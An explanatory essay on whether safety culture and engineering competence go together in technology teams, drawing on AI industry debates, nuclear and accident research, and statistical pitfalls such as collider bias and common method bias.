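# Do safety culture and engineering competence go together in technology development teams?

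## What is being compared, and why the question arises

Safety culture is the shared beliefs and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety in its daily work. Engineering competence is a team's ability to build and run a system that does what it should. People who run and regulate hazardous plants have cared about the link between the two since the 1980s. More recently, the question has come up in artificial intelligence (AI), because a few companies are competing to build systems that could do enormous damage if they went wrong, and some are visibly more careful than others.

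For AI, the question is whether the most reckless companies will also be the least competent, and therefore no threat. Building a very advanced system is hard, so perhaps only careful teams will manage it.

The answer matters for AI strategy. One familiar objection to slowing AI development is that criticism mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, so "the reckless ones will get there first". The blogger Scott Alexander raised this objection, and AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises it. It assumes reckless companies are able to get there. If they aren't, a careful company can slow down at little risk.

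Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a company can be reckless about safety and still be competent. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) warns that AI far smarter than people, if anyone built it with present methods, would kill everyone. The book's online supplement has an entry titled *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, which answers, "Not in general. Corner-cutting is often competitive." The entry gives the examples of Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests, and Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashed twice. Both remain giants in fiercely competitive industries. On this account, the push to get good products to market sooner and more cheaply than rivals led to the misconduct and also helps explain why the companies do well. The AI example is Elon Musk's xAI, which won a US Defense Department contract in July 2025 while a version of its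 chatbot Grok was still identifying itself as Adolf Hitler. Fortune (2025) reported that month that an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, a rival company, had called xAI's lack of safety reporting "reckless".

These cases show that companies that cut corners don't always fail. They can't show how often corner-cutting succeeds, because a company that cut corners and collapsed early is unlikely to come to mind as an example. They are also cases of commercial strength, which is not quite the same as engineering competence, since a company can win a contract or a market on price, timing or connections. Still, they may be enough for anyone worried about a catastrophe, because a reckless company can be dangerous without being the best in its field, as long as it is good enough to build the dangerous technology.

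The psychologist Steven Pinker expects the opposite in his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He argues that stories of runaway AI are self-refuting because they require people "so gifted" that they can design an all-powerful machine, yet "so idiotic" that they give it control of everything without testing it. He says engineers in advanced societies test a technology before they use it and keep adjusting it afterwards. He credits this culture of safety with cutting death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents over the twentieth century by more than 95 percent from their peaks.

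Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, told TIME in an interview (*Yann LeCun*) that anyone can imagine ways for a jet engine to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes "real talent and real expertise". TechSpot reported LeCun as saying that if developers realise a system isn't safe, "you just don't build it".

Together, these arguments imply that carelessness is a form of incompetence, and that difficult engineering weeds it out. A complicated machine fails in many ways before it works. To get it working, a team has to look for failures, understand them and fix them, and safety requires the same habits. A team without those habits would end up with something that breaks on the test bench.

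How far that argument applies depends on which failures a team must fix to succeed. It must fix whatever stops the product from working in its own tests, but it may succeed for a long time without fixing a fault that appears rarely or late, or that harms only other people. Jet travel is an example. Its engineers were gifted and tested their work, yet thousands of passengers died in the trial and error that led to today's safe airliners, according to a note TIME's editors added to LeCun's example.

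AI companies also hold a version of the optimistic view. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 statement about artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans), describes safety and capabilities as "correlated in many ways" and reports that the company's best safety work came from working with its most capable models. This claim is about research and does not address safety culture. A laboratory may well need a powerful model to study how powerful models go wrong, but its safety culture affects whether managers will hold back a product when the study finds a problem.

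### Safety culture, safety climate and safety performance

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Culture* (J. N. Sorensen, 2002) traces the term "safety culture" to the international inquiry into the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advised the International Atomic Energy Agency, placed the root cause of the accident in the "so-called human element". INSAG concluded that procedures alone were not enough and that plants also needed staff who understood the reactor well, audits to keep routine from breeding complacency, and constant awareness of the possible consequences of departing from procedure. It did not formally define safety culture until 1991. Under its definition, a plant has a safety culture when the characteristics and attitudes of the organisation and its people ensure that safety issues get, "as an overriding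 priority", the attention that their significance warrants.

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) takes its account of culture from the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, whose model is perhaps the one researchers use most. Schein defines an organisation's culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group learned while solving its problems. The assumptions worked well enough for the group to consider them valid, so older members teach them to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel. They can still be false or unwise, because a group that has skipped a check a hundred times without harm can learn, in the same way, to treat skipping it as correct.

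Some early definitions of safety culture included competence. INSAG wanted staff to carry out their duties with "full knowledge" and "sound judgement", and it treated plant availability, the share of time a plant is able to run, as one sign of how well a safety culture was working. If knowledge and smooth running are part of what safety culture means, then competent plants will have better safety cultures by definition. Sorensen complained in the survey for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that INSAG had assumed a link between its long list of good attributes and safe operation. The narrower meaning, the weight that safety gets when people decide what to do, avoids this circularity because it allows a team to be competent without caring much about safety, or the reverse. *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012), from the US nuclear industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations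 (INPO), comes close to this meaning with a commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals".

Apostolakis and Wu, whom Sorensen cites, questioned whether it is wise to treat safety culture separately from the culture of ordinary power production, because the same work processes and organisation underlie both. INPO calls safety, production and cost control "quite complementary" and observes that most American plants now do well on all three. If Apostolakis and Wu are right, that is a reason to expect safety culture and engineering competence to go together. But this is a claim about causes, so it needs evidence and can't be established by definition.

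Researchers can't observe shared beliefs directly, so they usually measure safety culture by surveying employees about the priority of safety. The employees' answers are called the safety climate, though many papers use the two terms interchangeably. Morrow and colleagues, for instance, use "safety culture" for what they measured with 2,876 questionnaires from 63 American nuclear sites. Surveys capture perceptions, which can be wrong. For example, workers at a plant that has avoided accidents by luck may sincerely report that it is safe.

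Safety performance means the accidents, injuries, near misses (events that could have become accidents but did not) and rule violations that actually occur. Even in careful research, safety climate can fail to predict performance directly. Morrow and colleagues report that Neal and Griffin followed work groups for five years and found that a better safety climate led to more motivation to work safely, and then to safer behaviour. Safer behaviour predicted fewer accidents in the following year, but safety climate by itself did not. Neal and Griffin's explanation was that climate is a less direct cause of accidents than behaviour. This is plausible, but it also means that a good survey result is weak evidence about next year's accidents.

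### Worker safety and system safety

Safety performance covers both worker safety and system safety. Worker safety is freedom from on-the-job injuries such as falls, burns and crushed fingers. System safety is freedom from large accidents that the plant or product causes. The oil industry calls this process safety, and it covers leaks, over-pressures, corrosion and metal fatigue.

BP's refinery at Texas City shows that a company can improve its injury rates and still be at risk of a major accident. In March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 people. BP had greatly improved its injury rates before the accident, according to Associated Press' *Report criticizes BP for poor process safety*, which quotes the findings of an independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker. The company had taken those rates as a sign that its refineries were also safe from major accidents. A US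 Department of Energy (2007) summary of the panel's report calls this a "false sense of confidence". A study that ranked refineries by injuries a year before the explosion could have counted BP as a success for safety culture.

Concern about advanced AI is almost entirely about system safety, whereas much of the research on factories and other workplaces is based on injury counts. Findings about workplace injuries may or may not apply to catastrophic failures.

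### Measuring engineering competence

Competence is no easier to observe than culture, so researchers measure its results. One is reliability, which nuclear operators track by counting unplanned shutdowns and by the forced loss rate, the share of power production lost to unplanned events. Another is output, such as how much a factory makes or how quickly a software team delivers working features. For AI developers, the obvious measure is their models' scores on standard tests of ability.

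Each of these measures has a flaw. A team can raise its output for a while by skipping maintenance, so output can overstate its competence. Test scores measure a model's ability, part of which comes more from money and computing hardware than from the engineers' skill. Reliability overlaps with safety. Morrow and colleagues count the forced loss rate as a measure of safety performance, along with the industrial accident rate, because an unplanned stop can be a sign of problems in how managers run the plant. The same rate could equally measure competence. A study that uses one figure for both qualities will find that they go together whether or not they really do.

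### What a correlation tells

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two measures rise and fall together, on a scale from -1 to 1. On a graph of one measure against the other, a correlation of 1 means the points for all the teams lie on a rising straight line, and -1 means they lie on a falling one. At 0, knowing a team's score on one measure doesn't help make a straight-line prediction of its score on the other.

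Squaring *r* gives the shared variance, which is the proportion of the variation between teams on one measure that goes along with variation on the other. If engineering competence and safety performance had a correlation of 0.4, the shared variance would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16 percent. The remaining 84 percent would come from other things, including measurement error.

Real figures in this field are about that size. Morrow and colleagues summarise three analyses, published between 2006 and 2010, that each pooled many earlier studies. The correlation between safety climate and accidents or injuries lay between -0.22 and -0.39, meaning that a better climate went with fewer accidents. That is a shared variance of 5 to 15 percent. The correlations with self-reported safe behaviour were higher, from 0.43 to 0.61, or 18 to 37 percent shared variance. Some of the difference may arise because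 the same people answered both sets of questions. All of these correlations relate how workers talk about safety to how safely they work, and none involves engineering competence.

A correlation of 0.4 is useful but allows many exceptions. If both qualities follow a bell curve, the more competent of two randomly chosen teams will also be the safer one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no link. An insurer could make money on that difference, but it is weak grounds for ignoring a particular reckless company on the assumption that it is incompetent.

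The correlation *r* also doesn't measure how safe the teams are overall. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that even the more cautious AI companies are reckless, and that Anthropic has a good reputation only because observers are "grading on a curve". If they are right, even the best company would not be careful enough, and this would be true even if competence and care were perfectly correlated.

### Three questions that look like one

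People who argue about skill and safety often have different comparisons in mind, and evidence for one can pass for evidence about another.

One question is whether more competent teams are safer than less competent ones. Most correlations measure this by comparing many teams at the same time. The argument about reckless companies also relies on this comparison, at least at first.

Another question is whether a team becomes safer as its engineering improves. This compares the team with its own past, and the answer can be the opposite of what a comparison between teams would show. Skilled typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, yet any typist who speeds up makes more mistakes. Pinker's falling death rates and LeCun's airliners are evidence of change over time, but they cover whole industries over decades and don't show whether the most careless manufacturer of 1950 was also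 the worst engineer. In AI the signs are mixed. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it was "becoming increasingly cautious" as its systems came closer to AGI. Three years later, Axios published *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The hazard grows too, so a company might double its precautions while its product becomes ten times as dangerous. In its statement, OpenAI asked for safety progress to increase relative to capability progress.

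If one company will reach some dangerous threshold before the rest, the most important question is whether the most competent team is also the safest. Among ten teams, with the same bell curves and the same correlation of 0.4, the most competent will also be the safest only about one time in four, and on average it will rank about fourth for safety. This calculation makes the optimistic assumption that the link between skill and care is as strong among the leading teams as elsewhere. A correlation across a whole industry, which includes many middling teams, is weak evidence for that.

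## What a correlation among successful teams can and cannot show

Suppose engineering competence and safety performance correlate at 0.5 across all teams. That would be a stronger link than the one between safety climate and accidents in any of the pooled analyses that Morrow and colleagues summarised. Even so, many teams could be highly skilled but not very safe.

We can estimate how many by assuming that both qualities follow a bell curve and measuring each in standard deviations, the usual unit of distance from the average. About two-thirds of teams lie within one standard deviation of the average, and only about one in 44 lies more than two above it. The best estimate of a team's safety is its competence multiplied by *r*. If *r* is 0.5, a team 2 standard deviations above average in competence has an estimated safety 0.5 × 2 = 1 standard deviation above average.

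Individual teams scatter around this estimate with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²) = √0.75 = 0.87. A team with this level of competence is less safe than the average team if it falls more than 1 below its estimate, or 1 ÷ 0.87 = 1.15 times the scatter. On a bell curve, this happens to about 12% of these teams, or roughly one in eight. A rival only 1 standard deviation above average in competence has about a 34% chance of being the safer of the two.

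The chance that the very competent team is below average in safety rises quickly as the correlation weakens, to 19% at *r* = 0.4 and 34% at *r* = 0.2. The correlation would have to be about 0.76 for that chance to fall below 1%.

Even among ten teams, the most competent is usually not the safest, and a similar pattern appears in many other fields. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, gives the example of tennis, where good players serve fast but those with the fastest recorded serves weren't the best of their time. Lewis explains this with an imaginary world in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are unrelated. If ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 are 3 above. With only ten people in the first group, it is unlikely that any of them is also extremely conscientious. Somebody among the 500 probably is,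 and that person ends up richer than all ten despite being less intelligent.

If safety and competence correlate at *r* = 0.5 among a thousand teams, the safest team would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in safety, but the best estimate of its competence is only 1.6 above average. About fifty of the thousand teams would be more competent than that estimate.

Lewis also considers whether too much of a good quality might do harm, and guesses that such hidden trade-offs are common. But even without them, the team that ranks highest on one quality may not rank highest on another. So if the most brilliant team in an industry isn't the safest, that isn't evidence that brilliance made it careless.

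### Looking only at the winners

These calculations assume a fair sample of all teams, but people usually study teams that succeeded, because the others closed or never built anything. Selecting teams this way can create a correlation that doesn't exist among all teams, or reverse one that does.

Statisticians call this problem collider bias. It arises when two things each influence a third and researchers select cases based on the third (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017, *Collider scope*). Here, competence and safety culture may both influence success, and the researchers look only at successful teams.

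Suppose a team's competence, C, and its safety, S, are independent, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that safety slows a team down as much as competence speeds it up, so that its success depends on C − S, as in some models of technology races. Only the tenth of teams with the highest C − S survive.

The survivors' average safety takes three steps to work out:

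1. C − S has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2 = 1.41.
2. The top tenth of a bell curve starts 1.28 standard deviations above the average, and its members average 1.755 above. The cut-off is therefore 1.28 × 1.41 = 1.81, and the survivors' average score is 1.755 × 1.41 = 2.48.
3. By symmetry, half of that score comes from high competence and half from low safety. The survivors average 1.24 above the population in competence and 1.24 below it in safety.

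The correlation among the survivors depends on how much C + S and C − S vary. Selection doesn't affect C + S, which is independent of C − S, so its variance stays at 2. But the survivors' scores on C − S all lie in a narrow band above the cut-off. The variance within the top tenth of a bell curve is only 0.169 of the original, which leaves 2 × 0.169 = 0.34. When C and S vary equally, their correlation is the difference between these two variances divided by their sum:

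*r* = (2 − 0.34) ÷ (2 + 0.34) = 0.71

So two unrelated qualities have a strong positive correlation among the surviving teams, because a more careful team needs more competence to survive. A team with average safety needs competence of at least 1.81, a team with safety of +1 needs at least 2.81, and a team with safety of −1 needs only 0.81. The careful teams that survive are therefore exceptionally skilled, while many of the careless survivors are only moderately skilled.

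Care makes a team less likely to survive in this industry, and 95% of the survivors are less safe than the average team that entered. Among the survivors, however, the most competent teams are usually the safest, so an observer who visited only them might wrongly conclude that care helps a team survive.

Now suppose that safety helps a team as much as competence does, so that the top tenth on C + S survive. The same steps give a correlation of −0.71, and the survivors average 1.24 above the population in safety. A team with poor safety can survive only if its engineering is superb, so the survivors with the best engineering tend to be less careful than the others. The observer might again conclude the opposite of the truth, this time that care holds teams back.

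Nor can the observer get the right answer by simply reversing the sign, because competence and safety may be related among all teams to begin with. This table repeats the calculation for several starting points:

| Correlation among all teams | Effect of safety on success | Correlation among the top tenth | Average safety of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hinders | +0.71 | −1.24 |
| 0 | Helps | −0.71 | +1.24 |
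| 0.5 | Hinders | +0.89 | −0.88 |
| 0.5 | None | +0.23 | +0.88 |
| 0.5 | Helps | −0.33 | +1.52 |
| 0.9 | Helps | +0.53 | +1.71 |

A positive correlation among winners can thus occur whether safety hinders success, helps it or makes no difference.

The size of the effect depends on the assumptions of this simple model. If safety hinders success, the correlation among survivors is +0.47 when half of all teams survive and +0.82 when one in a hundred does. If luck matters as much as competence and safety combined, the correlation in the top tenth falls from +0.71 to +0.26, though those teams are still 0.88 standard deviations below average in safety. Luck plays a large part in real industries, so selection alone probably rarely produces correlations as strong as 0.71. But a correlation of 0.26 is about as large as many of the real findings in this field.

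Researchers on human performance are debating this effect. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on science, music, sport and chess, and reported that peak performance correlates negatively with early performance among the highest adult performers. Michel Nivard, quoted in *Selektions bias* (2025) on the Danish blog Punditokraterne, replied that the two correlate positively in the whole population, and that looking only at the elite reverses the sign. *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint with simulations and long-term data from chess and athletics, supports that explanation. It reports that the strength of such patterns depends heavily on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite.

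This criticism shows that selection can produce the reversal, but it doesn't rule out other causes. The description of the elite may also be accurate even if the causal explanation is wrong. Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* accepts that young stars and adult stars overlap less than people think, but warns that a correlation within an elite-only sample doesn't show that early success does harm.

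To find out whether safety helps or hinders success in an industry, researchers need records of the teams that failed, preferably made before anyone knew which teams would fail. They can then compare teams of equal competence. A team with competence of +2 survives only if its safety is below +0.19 in the model where safety hinders success, and only if its safety is above −0.19 in the model where safety helps. Real data would be much less tidy, but careful teams would do worse than equally competent rivals if safety hinders success and better if it helps.

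Comparing the winners' average safety with that of all entrants is a cruder test. It can also mislead, because winners may be safer than average if competent teams tend to be safe, even if safety didn't help them win. A ranking of today's leading AI companies allows neither comparison because it leaves out the companies that fell behind.

### When one person rates both qualities

Even a complete sample of teams can give a false correlation if the measure of competence influences the measure of safety. The simplest case is a survey that asks the same people about both. An employee who is happy at work may give the team high marks for everything, while one who has just argued with the boss may give it low marks. People also like their answers to look consistent, and many assume that certain good qualities go together.

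*Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much larger correlations are when one person rates both qualities than when different people do. It uses 233 correlations from 59 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. For pairs of desirable qualities, the same-person correlation was on average 1.65 times as large. At that rate, a correlation of 0.5 between competence and safety ratings from the same employees would fall to about 0.3 if a separate group rated each quality, and the shared variance would drop from 25 to 9 percent.

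The ratio ran from 1.09 to 2.18 in the middle 60 percent of cases, so dividing a particular result by 1.65 gives only a rough estimate. Some of the gap may come from different raters seeing different sides of a team, which would make the lower figure too low. Podsakoff and colleagues note that some researchers think the problem is exaggerated, or even an "urban legend".

It is likely to matter most, however, when the true link is weak. Podsakoff and colleagues summarise seven analyses of where the variation in such ratings comes from. On average, 41 percent came from the quality that researchers meant to measure, 24 percent from the method of measurement, and most of the rest from random error. If the same 24 percent affects both ratings, the correlation between them will be:

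observed *r* = 0.41 × true *r* + 0.24

The ratings would correlate at 0.24 even if safety and competence had no true link. A true correlation of −0.3, meaning that more competent teams were less safe, would appear as +0.12. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.49 because random error lowers it. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the method affects both ratings identically. But the mathematical analysis in *The biasing effect of common method variance* shows the same general pattern: the inflation is larger when the true correlation is low, and the observed correlation can even have the wrong sign.

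The best remedy is to measure at least one of the two without the questionnaire. Researchers can survey workers about safety and measure competence from shutdown logs or delivery records, much as Morrow and colleagues compared questionnaire answers from nuclear plants with plant data. If only a survey is possible, they can ask a random half of each team about competence and the other half about safety, then correlate the team averages. Asking the same people at two different times helps less. Podsakoff and colleagues found that correlations between desirable qualities were only 1.21 times as large when both were measured at the same time as when they were measured at different times.

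### When reputation colours both ratings

Splitting a team in half removes the effect of one employee's mood, but not the effect of a reputation that everyone knows. People who know that a company makes excellent products may assume that it is careful as well. After a scandal, they may rate it lower on both. Outside experts are susceptible to this too, perhaps more than employees, because they have less to go on besides reputation. Podsakoff and colleagues describe a similar effect, in which people who find a leader charismatic tend to rate that leader as effective, even when this may not be accurate.

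*Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?* (Strauch, 2015) describes a ship whose crew struck a highway bridge while trying to pass under it. The company had gone beyond the legal requirements, audits had found only minor problems, and company staff believed the crew had good safety habits. The US National Transportation Safety Board, where Strauch worked, found that practice on board was much worse. It concluded that the company had grown complacent by relying on the ship's good record, its own safety measures and a well-trained, experienced crew. If a researcher had asked this company to rate the crew's competence and safety, both scores would have been high, and the safety score would have rested partly on the crew's reputation for competence.

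A researcher can reduce this bias by giving assessors a team's procedures, test reports and maintenance records with the team's name removed. Reputation also affects specific counts, such as the number of overdue repairs or the days between finding a fault and correcting it, less than it affects general impressions. Ratings from before a team became famous or notorious are useful for the same reason, if they exist.

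### When the accident is the evidence

Accident inquiries often conclude that an organisation had a weak safety culture. That may be true, but the weak culture can't explain the accident if the accident is the main evidence for it. Strauch quotes a 2007 editorial in *Safety Science* which complained that investigators found it "convenient" to add up their findings and blame an inadequate safety culture. *Investigating safety culture*, a set of training slides by Watson, Steel and French for British rail accident investigators, warns that a bad outcome "is not always evidence of poor safety culture" and advises care with staff surveys that follow an accident.

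A researcher who takes safety culture scores from accident inquiries will find a link between poor safety culture and accidents, whether or not one exists. If the inquiries also portray the engineers as incompetent, the same data will link incompetence to poor safety culture.

In a few cases, researchers have compared an accident inquiry with a survey from before the accident. Antonsen did this in *Assessing safety culture* for Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform that had a survey in 2003 and a gas blowout in 2004. According to Strauch's summary, the workers believed before the accident that people followed procedures and reported incidents much more than the investigation and later interviews indicated. Antonsen suggested that the workers had become complacent and developed a blind spot.

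A Dutch air force helicopter squadron took a safety culture survey in September 2013. In October, one of its helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing after a training mission. *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) compares the survey results with the accident inquiry. For each of 28 survey items, staff chose which of five descriptions best fitted their squadron, without being told which the researchers considered best. Their answers described a mature culture in which crews balanced the mission against safety, spoke openly and learned from earlier incidents. But the inquiry reported poor communication and too little priority for safety, and noted that a similar accident had happened three years before.

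One of the crew's decisions shows how much the outcome can affect how a decision is judged. The crew thought the parking spot the ground marshaller assigned was too small to be safe, so they refused it and taxied to another without the marshaller's help, which the rules allowed. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues placed most of these choices at the top of their scale for empowering employees, but according to the inquiry, the same freedom helped cause the accident. If the blades had missed the post, the crew's refusal would have been a good example of putting safety first.

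Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues follow Antonsen in trusting the inquiry more than the survey. They argue that investigators are more thorough and, unlike survey respondents, aren't describing themselves, so they have nothing to gain from flattery. This is a good reason to doubt the survey, which may have been too kind. But the investigators already knew about the light post, and hindsight may have made the inquiry too harsh. Only 31 of the squadron's 76 people answered the survey, and even an excellent squadron sometimes has an accident, so the word "inversely" in the paper's title is too strong for one accident in one squadron.

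Inquiries are still valuable for the many facts they gather. Hopkins, in *Studying organisational cultures and their effects on safety*, argues that researchers can use these facts to understand an organisation's culture. Strauch is more sceptical about judging culture directly and proposes that investigators ask whether the accident would have happened without a specific decision, and whether managers made that decision despite information that it was unsafe.

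Strauch applies this method to a subway collision in Washington, DC, that killed nine people in June 2009. Faulty track circuits failed to detect a stopped train, so the automatic controls drove another train into it. The transit authority had found the circuit failing six months earlier. It replaced components two months before the crash and did more maintenance six days before, but the circuit remained unreliable each time. The authority still didn't slow the trains on that stretch of track. Hindsight can't have created these facts, because the authority had the test results before the collision.

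But hindsight can affect which facts investigators look for. Other subways may also have run trains at full speed over unreliable circuits, and if none of them crashed, no one would have gone through their maintenance logs. To learn whether such neglect predicts accidents, researchers would need the same records from similar subways that had no accident, and the people scoring the records shouldn't know which subway had the crash. It would be better still to score many organisations in advance and wait to see which have accidents, as Neal and Griffin did with their work groups. That is practical for common injuries, but major accidents are so rare that the study would need a great many organisations or a very long wait.

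## Shared causes: how good management supports both

Suppose a technician at a power plant notices that a pump is vibrating more than usual. If she reports it, a trained crew can look up similar cases in the maintenance records and repair the pump at a convenient time. If she keeps quiet, the pump may fail while the plant is running. The plant would lose production, and if other equipment is also faulty, the failure could start an accident.

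Good management therefore protects output and safety in much the same way. It gets bad news to someone who can act on it, records errors so that people can spot patterns, and trains staff to recognise and fix faults. This is probably the best reason to expect competent teams to be safe as well. Managers have reason to do these things even if they don't care about safety for its own sake, because broken pumps also cost the business money.

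But if management quality is all that connects competence and safety, they correlate less with each other than either does with management quality. If management quality correlates at 0.6 with each, for example, competence and safety correlate at only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. For competence and safety to correlate at 0.76, the level at which very competent teams are almost always safer than average, management quality would have to correlate at about 0.87 with each.

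How a team became competent also matters. A company can improve its engineering by hiring brilliant people or buying better equipment. But unless its management improves too, the shared influence of management gives no reason to expect the company to become any safer.

### Westrum's three types of organisation

The sociologist Ron Westrum, who studied accidents in fields such as aviation and healthcare, classified organisations into three types by how they handle information. His typology dates from 1988, according to IT Revolution, a publisher of books on software management.

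In a pathological organisation, people care most about power. They hoard information or distort it to make themselves look better, and they punish whoever brings bad news. If the technician's pump fails, managers look for a scapegoat.

In a bureaucratic organisation, departments protect their territory and follow their own rules. Nobody punishes the technician for her report, but it may go unread because another department is responsible for pumps.

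In a generative organisation, people care most about the mission. Managers train staff to bring them bad news, departments share responsibility for risks, and people investigate the causes of failures.

Later researchers expanded the typology to five steps: pathological, reactive, calculative, proactive and generative. *The “Transparency for Safety” Triangle* describes these as steps towards the best attainable safety, with trust and information sharing increasing at each one. But organisations can't easily judge which step they have reached. The Dutch helicopter squadron was using a five-step scale of this kind when it described its own culture as mature, a month before its accident.

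Westrum's typology supports the idea of a shared cause because it attributes both good work and safe work to the flow of information. But the definition of a generative organisation doesn't require it to put safety first. IT Revolution describes such organisations as subordinating everything to good performance. If the mission is to launch a product before a rival does, a generative company might hear about every hazard promptly, discuss it openly and launch anyway, since managers who know about a danger still have to decide how much it matters.

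### Can good management prevent major accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have major accidents however well people manage them. These technologies are complex, so small faults can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly causes the next, leaving little time to step in.

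Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was minor, but together they misled trained staff.

Perrow also thought that such systems make contradictory demands on managers, which no organisation can meet at the same time. Their tight coupling requires strict central control because there is no time to improvise, but their complexity requires people on the spot to be free to work out what is happening.

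Official investigators drew a different lesson from the same accident. Morrow and colleagues quote the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1980 report, which said the principal deficiencies in reactor safety were "not hardware problems, they are management problems".

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations that seemed to have solved those problems. They studied air traffic control, an electricity company with a nuclear plant, and US Navy aircraft carriers. All used dangerous technology at a fast pace with very few serious accidents, and the researchers called them high-reliability organisations.

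On the carriers, aircraft land on a short, crowded deck among fuel and weapons, and the young crew changes constantly. The Berkeley researchers found that the crew trained all the time, that several people checked each landing, and that even the most junior sailor could stop one. La Porte and Paula Consolini reported in 1991 that people in these organisations followed the formal ranks in quiet periods but deferred to whoever knew most about the problem when the pace rose. This directly answered Perrow, since the same organisation was centralised at some times and decentralised at others.

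The psychologist Karl Weick suggested that if training and shared stories give everyone the same basic assumptions, people can act on their own and still act consistently. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who later described high-reliability organisations as preoccupied with failure, retell the story of a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship diverted its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day the sailor received a formal commendation.

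Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many near misses in what should have been a good case for the Berkeley group. The military had ample money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident, and it never had an accidental nuclear explosion. In one near miss, on a night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin set off the wrong alarm there, the signal for pilots to take off in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them before they left the ground.

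The alarm was itself a safety device, and Sagan argued that adding backups can create new ways to fail. His other main objection, which bears more directly on the shared cause, is that people who run hazardous systems may play down or hide near misses to protect their careers and reputations. Strong discipline and loyalty, which the Berkeley group saw as sources of reliability, can make near misses easier to hide. A highly skilled unit may therefore be poor at reporting its own problems.

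La Porte replied that the Berkeley group had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident. They had asked how certain organisations performed so much better than anyone expected. The two positions are therefore partly compatible, since accidents in some systems could be inevitable, as Perrow argued, and still be rarer in well-managed ones. Someone choosing between two airlines would care about the accident rate, but Perrow's claim is more important for a technology whose first major accident might be irreversible.

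The Berkeley studies are weaker evidence on whether good management causes safety. The researchers chose organisations with excellent records and described their habits, without comparing them with similar organisations that had poor records. Accident-prone organisations may train constantly and talk about failure too. A carrier on a peacetime exercise can stop flying to look for a tool, which may be much harder for a company with impatient customers.

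### The survey of American nuclear plants

The survey by Morrow and colleagues includes such comparisons because it covered 63 sites, 97% of those operating in the United States. In the summer of 2010, the researchers invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site to answer questions online and received 2,876 usable responses, an average of 46 per site. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and the final score used 60 statements on nine topics, including management's commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns, and the quality of training. The average score was 5.61, so most people thought well of their plant.

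Morrow and colleagues then correlated each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. The measures came from the regulator and from INPO, the industry's peer-review body. This table gives eight of them. An asterisk marks a correlation that would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no true link.

| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
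| Lost production (forced loss rate) | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Chemical impurities and corrosion products | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Harmful events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Inspection findings about identifying and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Allegations of safety problems made to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Level of extra oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Worker injuries | 0.01 | −0.25 |

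Higher numbers mean worse performance on every measure, so a negative correlation means that plants with better culture scores performed better. Across the 11 measures and both years, 21 of the 22 correlations were negative and 13 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about one significant result. Some of the measures overlap, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than these counts suggest, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

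The individual figures are less certain because, with only 63 plants, a measured correlation of −0.37 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.13 to −0.57. The change in the correlation for lost production, from −0.11 in 2010 to −0.31 in 2011, could easily be chance. Losses also varied about twice as much between plants in 2010 as in 2011, so a few plants with very long stoppages may have obscured the link in 2010.

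Of the 11 measures, only worker injuries had no significant correlation with the overall score in either year. Many of the survey's statements were specifically about nuclear safety, so the result fits the lesson of Texas City.

Unplanned shutdowns, lost production and chemical impurities, all taken from plant records, also reflect engineering competence. Their correlations with safety culture ranged from −0.11 to −0.45, which is about 1 to 20 percent shared variance. American nuclear plants with stronger safety cultures tended to run more smoothly, but the relationship was not close.

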